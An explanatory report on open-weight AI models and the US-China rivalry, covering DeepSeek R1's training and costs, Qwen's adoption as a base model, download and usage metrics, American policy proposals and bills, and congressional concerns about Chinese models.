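# Open-weight AI and the rivalry between the United States and China

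## How DeepSeek and Qwen changed the debate about open models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights. These are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are learned in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and modify it. Since 2025 the most prominent open-weight models have come from China, above all from DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen family. Their rise changed the American policy debate about open weights, which had mainly weighed misuse against innovation. By 2026 the debate was at least as much about which country would supply the models that everyone else builds on.

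The developer of a fully open model publishes the training data, code and methods as well as the weights, so that others can study or repeat the training. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, releases its Olmo models this way. Much of what the press calls "open-source AI" is only open-weight. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on the servers of its developer or licensed hosts, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface.

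When a model's weights are published, users can run it on private machines without sending data to its developer, or rent it from any hosting company that offers it. They can keep an old version and rerun it years later, or train the model further on specialised data to produce a new one, called a derivative. However, Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, warns against confusing open weights with open science, since training data and development procedures often remain secret and the model's behaviour stays very hard to explain. Running a large model well also takes specialised chips, engineers and monitoring. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that only a small subset of the people who buy AI services could turn published weights into a working service.

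Before 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the leading open-weight models under the name Llama, and debate about open models was largely about safety. Critics feared that criminals or terrorists would misuse models that no one could recall, while defenders said that openness made innovation cheaper and let outsiders check research. In July 2024 the NTIA (2024), a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, recommended that the government watch for risks but not restrict the publication of current models' weights. It had also considered restricting weights and actively promoting openness. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that the agency based its decision on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to the dangers of AI in general. Both sides of the debate assumed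 that the models worth having were American, and China came up mostly as a possible thief. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that same month in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal files that fit on a thumb drive, but would deny access to start-ups and universities.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the $5.6 million figure

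On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this type, o1, a few months earlier and kept its weights closed.

The technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the team got there. They started from DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model of December 2024, and first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model produced 16 answers. A program checked whether each final answer was correct and in the right format, and gave it a reward *r*. The training then compared each answer with its group:

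*advantage of an answer = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation*

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Nobody had to write worked solutions for R1-Zero to copy. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added several thousand conversational examples, more reinforcement learning and about 800,000 selected training samples.

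DeepSeek's announcement called R1 "on par with o1", which was fair for mathematics but overstated its general knowledge. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, and came close to o1 in competitive programming. It scored lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much lower on short factual ones (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports because its staff could not easily use o1 from mainland China.

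The terms of the release mattered as much as the scores. DeepSeek (2025) put R1 under the MIT License, one of the least restrictive software licences in use, and invited people to sell products made with it and to distil it (train other models on its outputs). It also published six smaller models that it had distilled from R1. American companies soon accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. R1 was still not fully open. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) welcomes the unusually detailed account of the training but does not call the model open source, because DeepSeek kept the training data. The R1 team also conceded that further training by outsiders could compromise the model's safety protections, which had earlier been the worry about Llama.

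The most widely quoted figure for DeepSeek's training costs, $5.6 million, is for V3, not R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the full training of V3 as 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The report states that this sum excludes earlier research and trial runs of architectures, algorithms and data. Because it counts only chip rental, it also excludes salaries and the price of buying the cluster's 2,048 chips. A later revision of the R1 paper puts that model's extra training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent. Renting chips for the final runs of both models would therefore have cost roughly $5.9 million. DeepSeek spent more than that on the research that led to them, but has not published the amount.

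Even on this narrow measure, V3 took relatively little computing time to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about eleven times as many chip hours (30.84 million), on better chips, for comparable or worse performance. The V3 hours are DeepSeek's own count, and Taboga notes that later analyses questioned the company's claims. The price customers paid was not in doubt. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

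Investors took about a week to react. Between the close of trading on Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January, by Taboga's figures, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0%, an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.0%. If a model nearly as capable as the best at the time needed so little computing, forecasts of chip sales looked too high. The companies' earnings season overlapped with those days, and Taboga does not try to separate R1's effect from that of other news, so the 17% fall is not an estimate of what R1 caused. The forecast of weaker demand turned out to be wrong. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

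The political reaction to the release of R1 lasted longer than the market reaction. On 27 January President Donald Trump told House Republicans in Florida that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. Four days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked on Reddit about publishing weights and conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy, though Altman added that not all colleagues agreed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to framing the release as a national contest. In a post that month, LeCun argued that R1 showed open models overtaking closed ones, not China overtaking America, since DeepSeek had built on open research from Meta and others. LeCun had a point about where the techniques came from, but once the best open-weight model was Chinese, it was hard to separate the progress of open models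 from the progress of China. OpenAI released an open-weight model of its own, GPT-OSS, in August 2025.

### Qwen as the common base

Although R1 drew the attention, Qwen became the model that other developers built on. DeepSeek itself made some of its six small R1 models by training Qwen models on R1's outputs, and made the others by training Meta's Llama models the same way. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the fullest count of such derivatives, following about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

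Much of Qwen's appeal to developers comes from its range of sizes. The Qwen3 family of April 2025 runs from 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 235 billion, which needs a server, so a developer can try an idea on a small model and move up without changing families. Alibaba also released models often. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 100 open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. Qwen3, a mid-2025 update and Qwen3.5 followed by February 2026. Alibaba published the open-weight Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits modification and commercial use. Meta's terms were also fairly generous, but they required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

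Qwen also benefited because few people adopted Meta's Llama 4, which came out in the same month as Qwen3. Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many different models, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. It is hard to say how much Alibaba's work and Meta's decline each contributed to Qwen's position. The timing suggests that both mattered, since Lambert and Brand date the turn to Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, when Llama was still strong.

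### What the download counts measure

Lambert and Brand assign each model to a region based on where its developer is headquartered, then add up downloads over time. Lambert leads the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, and so has an interest in the result, but the underlying data are largely public.

| Region | Downloads to March 2025 | Downloads to March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
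| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China passed the United States in late July 2025. The lead is mostly due to one company, since Qwen accounts for 942 million, or about four fifths, of the Chinese total. New derivatives are even more concentrated, with China's share at 70% in February 2026 and Qwen's at 69%.

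These totals are a weaker measure of use than they seem, because Hugging Face counts a download whenever any program requests a model's files. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI together (32.8 million). If a software team's automatic test fetches a 0.6-billion-parameter model each time someone changes the code, a hundred changes a day produce 3,000 downloads in a month, possibly without any customer seeing an answer. A bank that copies one of Moonshot's large models to its own servers and asks it a million questions adds only one download. Models under 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand count, so repeated automatic downloads weigh heavily in the total.

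Chinese developers rank differently by OpenRouter traffic than by downloads. DeepSeek's two main models handled up to 75.6% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025, although DeepSeek did not pass the French company Mistral in total downloads until January 2026. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, went from zero to 27.2% of those tokens within weeks of releasing a model in December 2025, but had very few downloads. Countries, however, rank the same by both measures, with China first. Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months.

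Lambert and Brand acknowledge other weaknesses. Hugging Face is not the only source of models, and Chinese users in particular have ModelScope. Cloud companies keep their own copies, which hides much commercial use. China also overtook the United States at almost exactly the point where the method changes. Up to 10 July 2025, the series uses figures that Hugging Face supplied for six leading developers, with abnormal spikes removed. From August 2025, it uses Lambert and Brand's own daily counts, without that filter. Some of the later gap may be noise that the filter would have removed, but noise is unlikely to explain all of a gap of 428 million downloads, and the data on derivative models show the same trend. The direction of the trend looks solid, though the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

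To correct for the flood of small-model downloads, Lambert and Brand propose a Relative Adoption Metric. It divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by the downloads that the tenth-ranked model in the same size class had at the same age:

*RAM = downloads of the model at day t / downloads of the tenth-ranked model of its size at day t*

A score above 1 means the model is ahead of that tenth-place mark. Two American models stand out. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 11 after 60 days. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 at every point measured.

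The comparison somewhat overstates the Americans' success. Their size class, 100 to 250 billion parameters, has few models, and by May 2026 the runner-up to GPT-OSS 120B was an old Mistral model with a sixth of its downloads. A Chinese model in the largest class, Zhipu's GLM-5, also reached a score of 20 after a month. Models can also recover from a slow start, as DeepSeek V3.2 did to become the fourth most downloaded model in the largest class by May 2026. Still, the scores are evidence against the idea that developers have stopped wanting American open models, since they quickly adopted the good ones when there were any. The newer American model makers remain far behind in total downloads. Nvidia, the Allen Institute, IBM and others like them collected about 56 million between August 2025 and March 2026.

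Taboga estimates that total traffic on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but traffic to those models still grew almost fortyfold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and many presumably came for low prices, so these shares are a poor guide to the AI market as a whole. Still, the figures suggest that open-weight models have mostly taken new demand rather than existing customers.

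### Which models researchers use

Scientific papers offer a measure of model use that automated downloads cannot inflate. In August 2026, Dunivin published an analysis of 21 million full-text articles. Software searched the articles for model names, and trained classifiers then excluded those that only mentioned a model or had used a chatbot to polish the text. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

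Papers that rely on a single model family show researchers' preferences most clearly, because the researchers had to choose one. The share of these papers using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's share reached 22.0%. Llama's share peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then fell to 8.6%. DeepSeek's was 3.0%, despite its fame. In papers that compare several families, Qwen appeared almost as often as GPT, at 62.1% against 64.6%.

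Dunivin also found that papers linked to Chinese institutions were much more likely to use Chinese models, which complicates the idea that the whole world has switched to Qwen. After adjustment for date and research field, a single-family paper from 2026 with a Chinese institution behind it had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model. For a paper with no visible link to China, the chance was 9.2%, compared with 18.5% for other open-weight models. A preference for openness alone does not explain the difference, because Chinese institutions do not also favour Llama or Mistral. The estimates are weakened by missing data, since Dunivin could identify an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 single-family papers that used Qwen. Published papers also lag behind practice by months, so they underrepresent newer models such as GPT-OSS.

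Using similar material, Jin and colleagues find instead that researchers in the two countries engage with Chinese open models at broadly comparable rates. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts, since Dunivin excluded mere mentions. The two accounts are more compatible on software developers. Jin and colleagues report that developers in both countries adopted Chinese models at similar speed just after release, but that adoption then levelled off earlier in the United States.

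American companies' use of Chinese models is harder to measure. Jin and colleagues searched US patents and found frequent references to Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost none to Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies discuss the Chinese models openly in their papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and procurement rules discourage firms from naming Chinese models in legal documents. If so, patents understate how much American products already depend on these models.

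## The case for building and protecting American open models

Supporters of American open models start from the observation that developers build on whatever capable model they can download. A start-up or university laboratory choosing a model to modify considers performance, price and licence before nationality. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the August 2025 statement that launched the ATOM Project. The most exciting research topic at the time was reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the method behind R1. Researchers did most of that work on Alibaba's Qwen models because they were strong in mathematics and code.

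Supporters also argue that whoever supplies the common base gains influence over what others build on it. The benefit is indirect, since Alibaba earns nothing when an American company runs a downloaded copy of Qwen. Lambert compares it to the attention and soft power that builders of open-source software have long enjoyed. *The American DeepSeek Project*, an earlier Interconnects essay by Lambert, gives more specific reasons for concern about Chinese models. American export rules keep the best chips from Chinese laboratories, so Lambert expects Chinese models to favour a rival set of software tools over time, at the expense of American companies. Chinese developers are also less accountable to American courts on matters such as copyright and deepfakes. And nobody can prove that a Chinese model will never leave weaknesses in the code it writes, though Lambert thought such weaknesses very unlikely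 in the near future. Lambert doubts that further training can fix these problems, even in models like R1-1776, a version of R1 that the American search company Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese censorship.

Supporters of American open models argue that restricting them would shift demand to Chinese models. An American rule can stop an American company from publishing weights, but it cannot remove the Chinese weights already on people's servers, and it gives a developer in Jakarta no new reason to pay for a closed model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that the United States must make safer open-weight models a national priority or cede the global ecosystem to China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* responds to the same concern by proposing a safe harbour for open weights, which would legally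 protect developers who meet set conditions.

The evidence is strongest on what developers choose, since Qwen's share of new derivatives reached 69% without any government forcing them to use it. The evidence on influence is weaker, because a company that runs Qwen on its own machines sends Alibaba no data, and Alibaba cannot switch the model off. How much a restriction would benefit Chinese competitors also depends on its terms. A ban on publishing would remove the American option altogether, whereas requiring a few weeks of testing before release would help them much less.

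China took the lead in open models while the United States had no general restriction on publishing weights. Llama 4 disappointed, and other leading American companies chose to keep their best models closed. Avoiding restrictions would therefore not be enough to produce good American open models, because someone would also have to pay to train them.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The Trump administration endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It argued that start-ups can use such models without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments can keep sensitive data in-house, and that academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. It added that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic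 value". The administration therefore wanted leading American models "founded on American values", but it did not explain how a widely used model would give its country of origin power. Promoting openness was a large change from 2024, when NTIA had settled for monitoring the risks.

Five recommended actions follow, and the most original concerns access to computing power. Most academics and many start-ups cannot afford the long contracts that giant cloud providers often require for access to large numbers of chips. The administration proposed to help a financial market for computing mature, on the model of commodity markets. A laboratory could then buy two weeks of chip time at today's price on a spot market, or use a forward market to fix the price now for chip time it needs next spring.

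Two more actions concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme led by the National Science Foundation that gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The administration wanted technology companies to contribute more to the pilot, and wanted a lean, lasting organisation to run the resource. It also asked the White House science office to produce a new national strategy on AI research, and NTIA to hold meetings to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

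None of these actions pays for training a model. The administration also left the decision to publish weights "fundamentally up to the developer" and limited its role to creating a supportive environment. Companies therefore face no official pressure to open their models, but the government cannot count on any of them to supply the leading open models it says the country needs.

The open-model section sets no budgets or deadlines, so it is hard to say when an action counts as done. Congress has at least started work on NAIRR. In June 2026, House members circulated a draft bill that would write the resource into law, FedScoop reported. That month, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved a package of bills that included the CREATE AI Act, which has the same aim, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. But as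 of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Nearly fourteen months after the plan, NAIRR still lacked a permanent legal basis. Open models received more direct help in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute to build fully open models for science.

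### From the American DeepSeek Project to ATOM

Lambert had proposed a more direct remedy in early July 2025, a few weeks before the Action Plan. The American DeepSeek Project called for a fully open model, which anyone could study and rebuild, that matched the scale and performance of the best models publicly available at the time. Lambert wanted it within two years and put the cost at roughly $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing.

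Lambert wanted both to compete with China, by making American or Western tools the default base for research again, and to avoid a future in which closed, profit-seeking companies controlled every model good enough for advanced products. An American monopoly of closed models would not achieve either aim.

On 4 August Lambert relaunched the idea as the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. In the project's statement, Lambert focused more on the number of laboratories than on any one company's failures. China had at least five laboratories releasing open models as good as or better than the best American one, while the United States relied mainly on Meta, which Lambert compared to a lone runner racing a whole team. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3 had outperformed every openly available Chinese model. A year later, Chinese models held the top ten places among open models on LMArena,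 where people vote for the better of two answers, and the top three in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The request's headline recommendation is for at least one laboratory with 10,000 or more leading chips, but the body of the text recommends several clusters of that size, so that the teams could learn from one another and the failure of one would matter less. Lambert insists on concentrating the chips, because spreading the same number over many small projects would leave none of them able to train a leading model. Lambert therefore considers programmes like NAIRR useful but insufficient. Each laboratory would need between fifty and a few hundred people, and the first frontier models were to appear within six to twelve months.

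A rough calculation shows why the number is so high. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which 10,000 similar chips could supply in about 12 days. The chips would spend the rest of the year on experiments and failed attempts, which DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million figure left out. At DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 chips for a year costs about $175 million. Lambert's earlier estimate would cover one such cluster for two years, but not two, which would cost about $700 million. The ATOM statement gives no total.

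ATOM also came with no money. Lambert described it as a community movement, said it was neither a fundraising drive nor a new organisation, and asked sympathisers to sign their names on its website. The appeal went to companies, philanthropies and government agencies, any of which could pay for a cluster.

### American open models since August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-OSS the day after Lambert's appeal, too soon to be a response to it. Nvidia has since published open models regularly, mainly in its Nemotron family. In May 2026 it adopted a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation for future Nemotron releases and for its open models in robotics, simulation and quantum computing. OpenMDW (2026), the project behind the licence, counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers using it by the end of August. The licence covers data, code and documentation as well as weights, but only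 those the publisher chooses to release. Meta has also returned to releasing open models with Muse Glimmer, which Hedlin cites as an example of an open-weight model small enough for a personal device.

These releases have not restored the American lead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability and open models held the next four. Later that month Hedlin wrote that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and gave GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), though otherwise hostile to Chinese models, agreed with the advocates of openness that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demanded. "Build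 the American Alternative" heads its recommendations.

Lambert's original aim was full openness, but the leading open models fall short of it, whatever their country. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Fully open models such as Olmo exist, but the two countries compete mostly with models whose users cannot see what went into them.

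*The ATOM Report*, a more recent work by Lambert, found high adoption scores for GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super, which strengthens the case that America's problem is supply. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, also signed the industry letter of July 2026, which asks for much less than ATOM did. It calls for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for shared datasets and tools, but does not mention a laboratory with 10,000 chips.

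### The industry letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organisations had signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) when it appeared on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft organised the letter and reads it as an attempt to stop the government from banning or limiting open weights on safety grounds.

The signatories' economic argument is that few tasks need a frontier model. A hospital can sort referral letters with a small model trained on its own records and use an expensive frontier model only for hard cases. They expect AI to be economical for billions of everyday tasks only if customers can match the model to the task. Open weights also widen competition, because many companies can adapt and host the same model, and this competition extends to chips, cloud services and applications. Customers of open models can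 also keep their data, move to another host and own any improvements they make, whereas customers of a closed model depend on its provider's prices and decisions.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" for security. Developers lose control of the weights on release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Closed models can also suffer breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot see, and if everyone relied on a few of them, one failure would affect many users. Open models let many more people look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

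That last claim relies heavily on the history of open-source software, and the analogy holds only in part. When someone finds a flaw in open-source code, its maintainers can correct it and users can install the update. A flaw in a model is harder to locate among billions of numbers, and an attacker can keep the old version. Outside scrutiny still helps honest users choose and protect their models, but it does nothing about the copies that others hold, a risk the signatories concede.

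Willison found the defence of distillation the one surprising part of the letter. The signatories describe training on another model's outputs as a common way to improve and test models, in the long tradition of learning from existing technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns, but want targeted legal and commercial measures against those efforts, not sweeping restrictions on the technique. They do not say how to distinguish legitimate from unlawful uses. Collecting millions of answers from a rival's model is technically similar to using a few thousand to check one's own, so a rule would have to distinguish them by permission, scale or purpose.

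Most of the first signatories had something to gain. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs open models, and Microsoft rents it out. Perplexity and Replit build products on models, so they benefit when models get cheaper, as do the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in. Mistral, Reflection and Arcee develop open models themselves. By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Later signatories included Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position.

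The letter does not directly address the charge of self-interest. Its implicit answer is that the public benefits from competition, which makes models cheaper and so brings AI to factories, farms and classrooms instead of concentrating the gains in a few companies. That answer is reasonable but incomplete. It is somewhat more credible because Google and OpenAI signed the letter, even though they earn far more from closed models than from open ones, and because people with less to sell have made a similar case. In September, Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) endorsed a call by a group led by Carnegie Mellon University for more American open models, on similar grounds of competition, local control and lower costs.

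Despite its title, the letter never mentions China, and the signatories' interests may help explain the omission. A cloud company can profit from hosting Chinese models such as Kimi or Qwen just as it can from hosting the American Nemotron, and a start-up saves money by using any of them. Avoiding "premature restrictions on open models," as the letter asks, would therefore also protect American companies' access to Chinese models. Lambert and the administration want American models to replace Chinese ones as the common base, but many of the signatories could do well even if that never happened.

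### Washington's policy since the letter

Within two weeks, the White House had exempted open models from its new vetting framework. Officials had drawn up the voluntary framework after an executive order of 2 June, and under it developers submit advanced models for a cybersecurity risk review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* adds that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that under its terms nothing in it should count as restricting open models after their release. The timing is consistent with the signatories' letter having influenced officials, but does not prove that it did.

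Critics told Axios that the exemption could help China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, said it could boost Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and suggested that the administration feared a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, answered that a voluntary scheme was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models, and that officials were still negotiating limits on their use separately. His answer does not address American open models. Developers can withdraw or repair a closed model after release, but they must act on test findings before releasing an open one.

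The main bill in Congress on open models is the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) records its introduction on 27 August 2026, and a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved it on 1 September. According to Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to identify what keeps people from using American open models, work with companies and start-ups to remove those barriers, and develop supporting policies. It would also assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, inaccuracy, and risks to data, supply chains and national security. It would then publish a comparison of the adoption, cost and performance of those models and American open models.

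Evans's summary mentions no money for training, so the bill would do more for demand than for the supply that Lambert finds lacking. Its definition of an American model could also cause trouble. Qualifying models must come from US persons, and the bill excludes models developed or made available by covered nations or entities they control. The summary does not make clear whether an American company's derivative of Qwen, a common kind of model, would qualify. The subcommittee's vote sent the bill to the full committee. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

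The administration was still making this argument on 15 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that Chinese companies were distilling closed American models and that more American open-source AI was key to pushing back (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). However, any American open model would also be free for Chinese companies to download, study and distil.

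On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, which represents makers of business software, had told lawmakers that companies across the economy already benefit from open-weight models, including through lower costs. Its chief executive, Espinel (2026), had argued in August that governments should not pick a winner between open and closed models, because software companies build with both and their customers expect to choose. These arguments support access to open models in general, and would apply even if the best ones continued to come from China.

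## The case that openness aids adversaries and Chinese models need limits

People who want limits on open models make two arguments about China, often without distinguishing them. The first is that once an American company such as Meta publishes weights, China's army and police can use them for free, and nobody can take them back. The second is that American companies that build products on Chinese models such as Qwen or Kimi may come to depend on developers who answer to Beijing. The remedies can conflict, because stopping American companies from publishing their best weights would keep those weights from the Chinese army but would also leave American businesses with fewer alternatives to Qwen.

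### Llama and the People's Liberation Army

The best-known evidence about American weights comes from a Reuters investigation, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). It described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 13B on military dialogues to build ChatBIT, which was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. They wrote that later versions might help with strategic planning and command. In other papers, researchers at a state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare, and a third group described using Llama for police work.

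Meta replied that any use of its models by the army was unauthorised. Its terms forbade military use and espionage, but Pomfret and Pang point out that Meta had few ways to enforce them once the model was public. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT achieved much, since its makers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, while most models are trained on trillions of tokens. That comparison is a little unfair, because adapting a finished model takes far less data than training a new one.

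The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they measured this or whether anyone had put the tool into service. The case shows that military researchers tried to use Llama and that Meta's licence did not stop them, but not that the army gained a useful weapon.

The claim that published weights cannot be recalled is much firmer. Meta, for example, could not have switched off Llama 2 worldwide after releasing its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can bypass a model's built-in safeguards through further training. A developer can still withdraw a closed model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched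 both off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They stayed off for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

The Chinese army now has less reason to want American weights. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese military tender of July 2026 for a cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The argument that openness aids adversaries would regain its force if an American company published the weights of a model clearly better than any Chinese one, which is close to what the ATOM Project wants.

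### What the House chairmen found

The fullest case against Chinese models came on 20 November 2026 from two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee. They opened their inquiry in April, according to the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), and drew on company documents, briefings and a classified annex that the public cannot check.

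Moolenaar and Garbarino begin their argument with three Chinese hardware makers. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. DJI's cheap drones then spread among police departments, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove because, according to the House Homeland Security Committee report, a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

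Their five findings run as follows:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and lack a comparable American alternative.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply training data.
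4. China publishes weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge for what it first gave away.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The first finding has good support. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's figures exclude companies that run models on their own machines, so total use could be much higher.

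The three companies that the chairmen studied use the models in different ways. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, the last of which is presumably DoorDash's. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base.

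These cases only partly fit the Huawei comparison. DoorDash told investigators that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Rural carriers, by contrast, needed years and federal money to remove Huawei's equipment.

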